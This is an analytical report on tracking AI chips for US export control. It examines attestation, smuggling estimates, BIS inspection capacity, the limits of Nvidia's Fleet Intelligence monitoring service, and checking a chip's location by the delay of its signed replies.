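# Self-built and independently audited compute tracking for AI chips and data centres

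## What compute tracking has to prove

Compute tracking means establishing where AI chips are, who uses them and how much computing they do. AI chips are processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), that train and run AI models in data centres. The best-known designer is the American company Nvidia. Governments want tracking mainly to enforce export rules. The same methods could later support reporting duties for AI developers or an international agreement to limit AI development.

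The export rules date from 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Such a control requires a government licence for a sale abroad, and the American rules still apply when a chip's first foreign buyer resells it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences and pursues violations. In November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees an unusual risk of diversion in these countries, meaning the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements.

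Suppose the operator of a data centre in Malaysia tells BIS that the 10,000 chips on its licence are in its halls. That statement combines four claims, and good evidence for one does not necessarily support the other three.

### Four questions inside one claim

The most basic question is where the chips are. An inspector can read their serial numbers in person, or a computer at a known location can measure how long signals take to reach the chips and return. Suppose one of these methods works perfectly and shows that all 10,000 listed chips are in the building.

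That result covers only the chips on the list. If the operator bought 12,000 and declared 10,000, every listed chip passes and the other 2,000 are never checked. Whether the list is complete is a separate question, and it is often overlooked. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, sort checks by location, user and use, and assume the inspector already has the list. A visit can confirm that the right chips are present only if there is a record of which chips should be there. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, which record past shipments but not what is in a data hall today. Its general record-keeping rule does not require inventory logs, but operators in one special programme, the Data Center Validated End Users, must keep them and report twice a year.

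Then there is the matter of who uses the chips. A customer in Shanghai can rent a server in Johor and never touch it. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listing smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access as separate ways round the controls. Until recently the distinction had limited legal weight, because BIS did not directly regulate cloud access. The November 2026 rule changed that. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, China included. All 10,000 chips can sit at exactly the address on the licence while the operator breaks the rule. (The rule exempts commercial recommender systems,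 such as those of online shops, so the kind of use can matter as well as the user.)

Finally, compute tracking has to prove how much computing the chips do. The amount of work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and the speed is measured in FLOP per second. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the class of Nvidia's H100, can together do 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At full speed, they would do about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP in a day and about 8.6 × 10²⁵ in a hundred days. An inventory of chips is enough to work out their maximum speed but not how much work they did, because they may have run at full speed or stood idle. Avellar and Grunewald note that a legal threshold for a training run needs to be set in FLOP, while a cap on the capacity that a cloud company may provide needs to be set in FLOP per second. The later section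 on counting computing work gives the full accounting, with allowance for idle time.

### How a chip identifies itself

Several technical checks rely on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of its identity and the state of its firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip). The manufacturer stores a unique secret key in each chip and holds a matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them. To test a chip, the verifier sends it a random number that has never been used before, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature, which the verifier checks against the public key. A recording of an earlier reply fails the test because it contains the wrong number.

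So 10,000 valid replies show that 10,000 listed keys were in hardware with power and a network connection at the moment of the test. They do not show where that hardware was, because a chip in Shenzhen can return as valid a signature as a chip in Johor. Location verification times the exchange and uses the delay to calculate the chip's maximum distance, which is a separate inference with its own weaknesses. The signature also does not show who rents the chip or reveal anything about chips that nobody challenged.

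Even so, attestation is much better than a serial-number label. Avellar and Grunewald warn that people can forge the serial numbers on chips and racks, and suggest using them as a quick check before confirming with attestation from a chip that is switched on. American prosecutors allege that people connected with Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers, as GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* recounts. Dummy servers would fail attestation because they cannot produce the required signature.

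### Who designs, operates, holds and checks

A compute-tracking tool can be both self-built and independently audited, because "self-built" describes who made and runs it, and "independently audited" describes who checks it. People often treat the two as alternatives, but it is more useful to ask who designs the tool, who operates it, who holds the data, and who checks the tool and its readings. Three simple arrangements show the range of ways to divide these roles.

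| Arrangement | Designs | Operates | Holds the data | Checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller runs everything | Seller | Seller | Seller | Nobody outside |
| Seller builds, outsider tests | Seller | Seller or its customer | Seller, with access for the tester | Outside tester |
| Outsider runs everything | Outside auditor | Outside auditor | Outside auditor | Regulator |

Nvidia's customer inspections come close to the top row. It requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines, and to take part in inspections in person. According to GZERO Media, Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these visits to local salespeople, who have an incentive to make further sales. Nvidia also built the tracking software Fleet Intelligence. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Huang offered the software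 to senators in December 2026 as part of his answer to smuggling.

Policy proposals can also belong in the top row. Avellar and Grunewald give location verification by signal delay their highest rating for effectiveness. In their plan for introducing it, the chip manufacturer writes the firmware, the manufacturer sets up the landmark servers (trusted computers at known places that time the replies), and the exporter or the end user starts each test when BIS asks for one. No outsider takes part in any of these steps. The scheme would move into the middle row only if somebody with no stake in the result tested the firmware and the servers and saw the raw timings.

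The bottom row is mostly a proposal. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that BIS accredit private audit firms, which importers of certain goods would have to hire. Each auditor would write its own audit plan for BIS to approve, and BIS could penalise auditors that failed to carry out their plans. No such accreditation exists yet. BIS does already visit foreign buyers itself, which puts an outsider in the first three roles. The Commerce Department's inspector general fills the fourth by auditing BIS.

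### Three kinds of adversary

A check that stops a careless reseller may not stop a government. Avellar and Grunewald rate their methods against brokers, commercial buyers who hide behind shell companies or intermediaries, and well-resourced, state-linked organisations.

A broker buys chips to resell them to a forbidden destination. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to such a scheme. According to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, they used falsified shipping records to export or try to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. Because a broker has to ship the chips onward fairly soon, a location check that starts when they should be running would expose most of this trade, if only because the chips would fail to respond.

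Shell companies hide the real buyer's identity from the seller. According to Grunewald in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the GPUs legally, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000, as many as the imaginary data centre above holds. A shell company can also keep the chips at the licensed location and rent them to the hidden buyer, in which case the chips pass every location check and only a check on users can catch the scheme.

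A state-backed organisation can attack the check itself, perhaps by taking control of a landmark server and falsifying its timings, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. A friendly host government can also keep inspectors out. This happens often enough that BIS has a rule for it. If a government blocks a check and it is still incomplete 60 days after BIS adds the company to its list of unverified parties, BIS begins proceedings to place the company on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, according to Mondaq's *BIS End-Use Checks*. Estimates of how well any method would withstand such an opponent are largely guesswork at present. Avellar and Grunewald say their ratings are their own judgement and have not been tested empirically.

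Their scheme does not account for corrupt insiders at the seller, yet the largest American case, involving Super Micro, concerns alleged insiders, including a co-founder who sat on the company's board. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* describes a separate case in which the Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people associated with Nvidia, Super Micro and three other firms of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers, 74 of which reached China. The American defendants are presumed innocent, and an accusation against staff does not prove wrongdoing by the company. But where the seller fills all four roles, one dishonest employee could defeat the check, and a better tool might not help.

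### How many chips go astray

The smuggling of AI chips is no longer in dispute. On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He said the smuggling occurred far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

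The size of the trade is much less certain, and the published figures measure different things. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that the research group Epoch AI puts the cumulative total by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI converted various chip models into H100s by computing capacity, so the number of physical chips may be quite different. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected or what share of the suspect shipments arrived. The total excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

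In November 2026, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, published a higher estimate: more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. It gave no chip count, but Tom's Hardware calculated that 1.5 gigawatts would equal 1.5 million chips if all were B200s rated at 1,000 watts, or about 2.1 million if all were H200s rated at 700 watts. Both numbers are too high if the 1.5 gigawatts also includes power for cooling and the rest of each server, so the estimate is best treated as a sign that the total could be large. A further figure in circulation, 276,000 chips for 2026, rests on an assumption by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that smugglers would take 4% of planned American production.

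Documented cases add up to far less. C4ADS, a non-profit that works from trade records, found 50 suspicious shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. Court figures are larger but easy to misread. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say an intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that servers worth at least $510 million were shipped to China within a few weeks in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 describes the case as a conspiracy to export the full $2.5 billion of servers to China. The $510 million figure is a better measure of diversion, though it is still an allegation.

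### How many people are looking

BIS's main tool abroad is the end-use check, a visit to a foreign buyer before a licence is granted or after the goods ship. Grunewald put the number at about 1,500 a year, but the annual report has a newer figure of 1,840 checks in 73 countries for fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. These checks cover every kind of controlled good, from machine tools to chemicals, and Grunewald thinks very few are likely to be routine checks on AI chips. Comparing 1,840 checks with millions of exported items understates the coverage of chips, though, because one visit to a data centre can cover thousands of them.

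Export control officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 1,600 of the checks, or 88%. Sources differ on how many officers there are. Axios (2025) reported 12 in June 2025, and a congresswoman said 11 at a House hearing in February 2026, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. A Mondaq account of the budget request for fiscal year 2027 says BIS would go from 25 officers to more than 65. The 25 may include funded posts that BIS had not yet filled, which would explain the difference, but this is a guess. If there were 12 officers, each carried out about 135 checks in 2025.

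The number of officers in the region matters more for the imaginary data centre in Malaysia. According to Grunewald, BIS had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia in early 2026. Recruitment is under way, so this may have changed. If it has not, one person covers four of the five countries that BIS singled out in November.

BIS's budget would grow from $235 million in fiscal year 2026 to $450 million in 2027 if Congress approves the request, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. But the shortage of staff is only part of the problem. The inspector general's June 2026 audit, summarised in Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026), found that BIS managers did not consistently make sure that checks in China and Hong Kong took place, or that anyone reviewed the results on time. The checks there reach less than 1% of the items exported each year.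 At the 2025 rate of 135 visits each, 65 officers would manage about 8,800 visits a year worldwide, covering all controlled goods. Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the shortage that private companies will have to do much of the checking, and the company that sells the chips is best placed to start.

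## Who builds, runs and reads the tracker: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has made a start with Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data-centre chips. The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia, and sees the results on a dashboard. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the service for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The announcement mentions audits of customers by BIS, but no audit of the service itself. Nvidia designed the system, runs the central part of it and holds the data, with little outside checking.

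### A maintenance tool first

In December 2025 Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as an optional service, still in development, that would help data-centre operators find failing parts, overheating and wasted power. Nvidia did not introduce it as a way to catch smugglers, and said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

The same month, Reuters reported in a story carried by The Standard that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was running in. This does not contradict the denial, because customers could decline to install the software. China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned Nvidia about backdoors, so the company had a reason to stress that the software was optional.

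Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available on 11 May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, had tried early versions. Nvidia's launch post again focused on uptime, power and return on investment, and did not mention smuggling. Nvidia's documentation describes the product as inventory, integrity and health monitoring.

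This history matters because an operator looking for a faulty GPU wants accurate readings, while one who has sold 2,000 GPUs to a broker wants false readings and controls the servers that produce them. A tool can work well for maintenance and still be easy for a dishonest operator to fool, so we can infer little about its value as evidence from its record as a maintenance product.

### From the chip to the dashboard

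If the operator of the imaginary Malaysian data centre enrols all 10,000 of its licensed chips, a program on each server, which Nvidia calls the agent, reads each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory and error codes, and how busy it is. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's code under an open-source licence and says the agent uses less than 100 megabytes of memory and under 1% of the server's processor time. The agent only reads data and cannot change the machine's settings. It can send its readings over the network or, in an offline mode, write them to local files.

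Normally, the readings go to Nvidia's cloud, which compares them with the machine's history and alerts the customer to faults. The only chip signature Nvidia describes is for a separate integrity check, so the ordinary readings appear to be no more trustworthy than the server that sends them.

The integrity check runs once a day or on demand, using the attestation method described earlier. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them with credentials that trace back to Nvidia, and the agent forwards the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware. It then returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, which shows the result on the dashboard.

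A pass means that a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware responded that day. The check tests whether the configuration is up to date as well as untampered, so a late update could presumably cause a fail as easily as an attack could. An auditor needs the measurements themselves to tell which happened.

Gail Frederick, an engineering leader at Nvidia, runs the teams that deliver both Fleet Intelligence and the company's GPU attestation services, according to Nvidia's profile *Gail Frederick*. This is a sensible way to organise the engineering, but an error or a bad decision in that group could affect both, so the attestation service is not an independent check on the dashboard.

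### Older chips depend on the operator's honesty

Fleet Intelligence works with three generations of data-centre GPU: Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the newest. Attestation doesn't work on Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, the models in the Hao Global smuggling case. The tool's evidence is therefore weakest for chips that smugglers are known to have traded.

Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 chips are Blackwell B200s and 4,000 are H100s. Each day the dashboard can show up to 6,000 results backed by a chip's signature, while the other 4,000 entries depend on whatever the agent sent. The operator has full control of its own servers and the agent's code is public, so a competent programmer could write a version that reports the serial numbers of 4,000 H100s now in Shenzhen, along with plausible temperatures. Nvidia might detect anomalies in the data its cloud receives, but outsiders cannot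 see which checks it runs. Keeping the code secret would only slow the operator, who could still alter the program or imitate its messages.

Newer chips have a smaller gap. Nvidia's installation instructions limit this use of attestation to systems not in confidential-computing mode, which shields a customer's data from the company operating the machine. A cloud company that sells this protection would need another way to prove the identity of chips running in that mode.

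Nvidia was already aware of the problem with older chips in December 2025, when an official told Reuters that the company was examining options for Hopper and for Ampere, the generation before it. In the launch post five months later, Hopper still lacked attestation and Ampere was not on the list of supported chips. The November announcement does not say which generations the new requirement covers. If the requirement covers Hopper, some neoclouds will have to use a tool that cannot give signed proof for their chips.

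### What the tool knows about location

Nvidia and the press have described the location feature quite differently. In the December and May posts, Nvidia mentioned location only in connection with compute zones, which are groups of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud site. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains how customers can limit a report to one zone. Nvidia lists zones, alerts and inventory reports among the functions of the client program that customers use to retrieve their fleet's data, but it lists no separate location check.

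A compute zone looks like a label that the customer attaches when enrolling a server. If so, a zone named "Johor 1" does not prove that the server is in Johor. Tom's Hardware inferred from the zones that the software can detect where the hardware is, and TechSpot claimed that it can pinpoint each GPU, but a label would not support either claim.

The Reuters account is better evidence. The official said that the software would estimate location from the delay in communicating with servers run by Nvidia, about as well as other internet-based location services do. This suggests that it could identify the country a chip is in, but not confirm that the chip is in the building named on a licence. Nvidia had not yet released the feature at the time of the report.

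In November, Nvidia said that customers could use Fleet Intelligence to verify the "identity and location" of their products but, as TecnoAndroid pointed out, did not say how. The released product may time the replies, rely on compute zones, or use some other method. A BIS officer who receives a location from Fleet Intelligence should therefore ask how Nvidia obtained it. If it came from a compute zone, it may be the operator's own declaration, returned through Nvidia's cloud.

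### 100,000 GPUs out of how many?

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the number is growing. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company has checked the figure and that Nvidia gave no total to compare it with.

In the Institute for Progress estimate cited in the previous section, 276,000 chips were 4% of planned American production for 2026, which implies a total of about 6.9 million. 100,000 chips would be roughly 1.4% of that total. This percentage is a poor measure of coverage, because many of the 6.9 million chips will go to buyers that the new requirement does not affect.

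The tool's coverage of neoclouds outside the United States depends on how many Nvidia GPUs they hold. The 100,000 chips it is said to cover would be at most half of a total of 200,000, or 5% of 2 million. The share could be lower, because the 100,000 may include chips that belong to American customers such as Lambda. Nvidia also does not say how many of the 100,000 are Hopper chips without attestation, or whether "covers" means that a chip is reporting now or was enrolled at some point.

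Nvidia could publish the number of enrolled chips by country and generation, which would help a great deal. The total including unenrolled chips might be harder to provide, because Nvidia sells mostly to computer makers and may not know how many of its chips each neocloud ended up with.

Even with high coverage, the untracked chips would not be a random sample. Customers have so far joined by choice, and a company that diverts chips has a strong reason not to join. If the tracker covered 90% of chips, most of the diverted ones could easily be in the remaining 10%.

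### A requirement without a date or a penalty

The new requirement is meant to deal with companies that don't take part, but Nvidia has published very little about it. Voltgrid News found no start date and no consequence for operators that decline. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also reports that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty.

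Voltgrid News says that buyers must now use the tool as a condition of purchase. That is a reasonable guess, though Nvidia's announcement does not use those terms. The obvious sanction is to refuse future sales, which would be serious for a company that needs each new generation of chips but would do less about chips already delivered. If a neocloud bought its servers from a computer maker, or from that maker's customer, Nvidia may have no contract with it. The duty to use the tool would then have to pass down the chain of sales, and each company would have to enforce it against its own customers.

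The requirement is also narrow. It would not cover a shell company that presents itself as a manufacturer or a research institute, because such a company is not a neocloud. It also seems to exclude an American neocloud with a data centre in Malaysia, since Nvidia's wording depends on the provider's nationality, not the chips' location.

It is also unclear who will see the readings. TechRadar writes that the system will let Nvidia verify chips during BIS inspections, but Nvidia says customers will verify them for BIS audits. In that case, the customer being audited would produce the evidence. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive data between audits. If it does not, the system will take readings all day, but BIS will see them only when one of its few officers has time for an audit.

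Some customers may adopt the tool voluntarily. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his firm would use it if that helped customers get approval for GPUs. He also complained that customers who had already passed background checks in Malaysia now face another layer of compliance. Faster licensing for enrolled chips would be a strong incentive, but BIS, not Nvidia, would decide whether to offer it.

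### What the Senate hearing added

The hearing on 3 December filled few of these gaps. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) gave no start date, penalty or coverage rate for Fleet Intelligence and conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports Huang as saying that Nvidia requires its direct customers to follow the export rules but can see very little of what happens after that. Business Today also reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed to his earlier claims that Nvidia tracked every chip. His newer statement is more consistent with Fleet Intelligence, which has so far been voluntary and covers an unknown share of sales.

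The most useful evidence concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company. Huang said servers often sit in boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. Nvidia went to inspect Megaspeed's shipments, including at a site in Malaysia, and Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. According to The Korea Times, Huang said Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed of trying to hide some of the boxes from it. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. Megaspeed says it follows the law, and the Justice Department is investigating.

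Fleet Intelligence would not have helped with those boxes, because it works only after somebody has unpacked a server, switched it on, installed the agent and enrolled the machine. A broker who forwards sealed boxes to China does none of this, so the chips are never listed on the dashboard and it shows nothing wrong. To catch the broker, somebody has to compare enrolments with shipping records and ask about every chip that has not been enrolled by a deadline. Nvidia set no such deadline in its announcement. It says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, and in the Megaspeed case a visit raised the alarm.

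Even within Nvidia, it is not clear who has been responsible for acting on a warning. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia set up a board committee in November to oversee export controls, and is now looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board. Both changes could improve the company's response to a warning, but neither gives anyone outside Nvidia access to the readings.

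### What an outsider can check

Outsiders have good access to the customer's end of the system but poor access to Nvidia's. The table shows the path of a reading from the server to the final report.

| Part of the system | Who controls it | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent on the server | The customer runs it; Nvidia wrote it | The published code, and its output on a test machine |
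| Ordinary readings | The customer's server, then Nvidia's cloud | Little, without access to the server |
| Signed evidence from newer chips | The chip, using credentials that trace back to Nvidia | The signature, if the auditor can obtain the evidence |
| Comparison with reference values | Nvidia | The pass or fail result |
| Rules for spotting faults and oddities | Mostly Nvidia; customers can set some alerts | The alerts, but not the rules inside the cloud |
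| Inventory report | The customer selects the contents; Nvidia signs it | Whether it came from Nvidia's service and is unaltered |

Nvidia publishes the agent's code, so an auditor, or a customer worried about spying, can read exactly what the standard program collects and compare this with its output. But a given server may be running different code. Nvidia's installer for the separate client program verifies that the download is genuine, which protects customers against corrupted files but doesn't stop a customer from replacing a program after installing it.

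The signed inventory report is the feature best suited to export control. Nvidia signs it cryptographically so that a third party can confirm that Fleet Intelligence produced it and that nobody has changed it since. Nvidia recommends the report for audits and regulatory compliance. If the Malaysian operator deleted 500 missing chips from the file, or added 500 that do not exist, before sending it to BIS, the signature would no longer match and the fraud would be obvious. If the file were an ordinary spreadsheet, BIS would need another way to detect the change.

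The signature cannot correct false or missing data in the report. If a fake agent reported 4,000 H100s that don't exist, Nvidia's signature would confirm only that its service had received and listed that data. If the operator never enrolled 2,000 extra chips, a genuine report would omit them. Customers can also limit an inventory report by time, zone, group of servers or tag, so an auditor should choose these settings or watch the operator do it. Another setting controls how long the service keeps data. If that period is short, an operator could legitimately have no record of where its chips were six months ago.

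An independent auditor could improve on this without seeing all of Nvidia's software. The simplest step is to obtain the signed evidence directly and repeat the comparison with Nvidia's reference values, which would show whether Nvidia's pass and fail results are accurate. An auditor could also test the whole service. With an operator's help, but without warning Nvidia, it could switch off 50 servers, move some to another site and run an altered agent on a few more. It would then record how many of these changes Nvidia noticed, how long it took and whom it told. Nvidia's announcements give no such figures for Fleet Intelligence, though they would be more useful to a regulator than the number of enrolled GPUs.

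### Why Nvidia runs it, and what it stands to lose

There is a good case for giving Nvidia a large part in any such system. The chips' credentials trace back to Nvidia, and it generates the reference values as it builds the firmware. An auditor working without Nvidia would need another source for both, and there is no obvious one. Nvidia also has experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service. Unlike a government tool, Fleet Intelligence gives honest operators a reason to install it that is unrelated to export rules, because it is free and helps them find faults.

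Nvidia earns money when it sells a chip, wherever the chip ends up. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* cites Nvidia as saying that its direct sales to Chinese data centres were near zero in August 2026, so a diverted chip will normally appear in its accounts as a sale to somebody else. A tracker that exposes the diversion may lose Nvidia a customer and strengthen the argument for tighter limits on its exports. In July, Nvidia warned that new restrictions on remote access could have "a material impact on our business", according to the same article.

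None of this proves that Nvidia would hide a bad reading. It stopped selling to Megaspeed, a large customer, on suspicion alone, and it risks prosecution and the loss of its licences if it knowingly supplies smugglers. But these pressures are strongest when the evidence is clear. More often, Nvidia will have to decide whether to call a customer about 300 GPUs that have stopped reporting, or whether to delay the next delivery over a failed check. A company's interests can easily influence such decisions without anyone acting in bad faith. An auditor with its own access to the readings could see which warnings Nvidia had dropped.

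### The dispute over what Nvidia can do

Nvidia's interest also complicates an argument in Congress about whether mandatory tracking is technically possible. The Chip Security Act, a pending bill, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips. When lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, they said the technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

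Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia told him something different. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, in which he said Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Foster supports the bill, and a remark in a meeting can leave out conditions that an engineer would add on paper, so his account is not strong evidence by itself.

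Nvidia had avoided the question in its public statements. According to Infobae, it confirmed to Reuters in December 2025 that its software could indicate which country a chip was in, but did not confirm whether it would use this against smuggling. When *MIT Technology Review* asked about feasibility in October 2026, Nvidia did not address it and replied that known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had.

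The announcement of 30 November partly answers the association's objection. Nvidia now offers Fleet Intelligence as a means of verifying location for BIS, so it is hard to argue that no form of location tracking is feasible. The bill would also accept site inspections or company declarations, which nobody doubts are possible. The objection still has some force against stricter forms of tracking. Software that reports the country of a cooperative customer's Blackwell chips is much easier to build than a system that also works on Hopper chips and withstands an operator's attempts to deceive it. Foster's account, as reported, does not distinguish between the two, and Nvidia has not published test results for either.

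## Checking a chip's location by signal delay

The stricter forms of location tracking rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Delay-based (or ping-based) location verification measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message, which sets a maximum on how far away it can be. If the response is quick enough, the chip must be nearby, whatever its operator claims.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favours locating a chip by timing its replies because this is harder to fake than the alternatives. Timing gives a position only to within 10 to 1,000 km, but export rules that apply by country can often tolerate an error of 100 km. IAPS puts GPS accuracy at 3 to 100 metres in most cases, but warns that equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals and that reception is unreliable inside data centres.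 Nearby phone masts and wifi routers can locate a chip to within 50 to 500 metres in cities, but this typically requires an antenna on the chip and relies on insecure signals.

### From a reply time to a distance

The test is an ordinary attestation challenge with a clock attached. A landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts timing, and it stops when the chip's signature arrives. The measured time covers the journey out, the signing and the journey back, so:

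distance ≤ (round-trip time − processing time) × signal speed ÷ 2

Dividing by two accounts for the round trip. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance. In a vacuum, where light is fastest, the limit is 150 km.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore tests a chip that the imaginary Malaysian operator has declared in Johor, just across the strait. The reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, 2 of which the chip spent on signing. That leaves 4 milliseconds for the signal to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 400 km from Singapore if the signal went by fibre. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, and the round trip by fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

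The processing time is the least certain number in this calculation. If the operator got the chip to sign in 0.5 milliseconds, the signal would have 5.5 milliseconds to travel and the chip could be 550 km away. A careful verifier therefore subtracts only the shortest time in which the chip could sign, or subtracts nothing. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which describes a way to locate rented chips, makes no allowance for processing time in its formula. By that formula, the chip in the example is within 600 km if the signal travels by fibre, or 900 km if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hong Kong is still much too far away.

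A circle with a 400 km radius around Singapore also includes Kuala Lumpur and a large part of Sumatra. The result rules out China as the chip's location but cannot distinguish Malaysia from Indonesia. More landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must be inside the circle around each one.

A later, unsigned design document with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics to describe how this would work. The first landmark that a chip contacts passes the chip's address to other landmarks near the chip's declared site. Each of these typically pings the chip 20 times and keeps only the shortest reply time, because temporary congestion can only slow replies.

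Most GPUs cannot run this exchange, so the server's main processor (CPU) handles the messages for them. If the GPU proved its identity once and the CPU then answered the pings, a CPU in Johor could pass the location check for a GPU in Shenzhen. The GPU therefore has to sign the message that the landmark times. The design document allows the CPU to relay signed messages but not to generate them.

The chip can also do the timing itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure hardware that would let a chip measure its distance from a landmark without identifying itself. The chip would then certify only that it is in a permitted area, which protects the owner's privacy. But the verifier would have to trust the chip's clock and software, whereas if the landmark does the timing, the verifier has to trust only the chip's signature. The signature is reliable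 only if the secret key stays in the chip, since anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

### Why a slow reply proves little

An operator can easily slow a reply by holding it back or routing it on a detour, but cannot make it travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore lets officials "rule out that the chip is further away", as Grunewald told Transformer, while a slow one rules out very little. If the Singapore landmark measures a round trip of 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km by fibre, which includes both Johor and Hong Kong. The delay may come from a chip in Shenzhen or a badly routed connection in Malaysia.

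Avellar and Grunewald list added delay as a way to evade the check, because it obscures where a chip is. This works only if failing the check has no consequences. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, treats an overly large possible area as suspicious in itself and would require the company to alert the authorities. This seems right, because a regulator can require the owner to produce a fast reply near the declared site, and treat the chip as unverified until it gets one, without having to find a smuggled chip.

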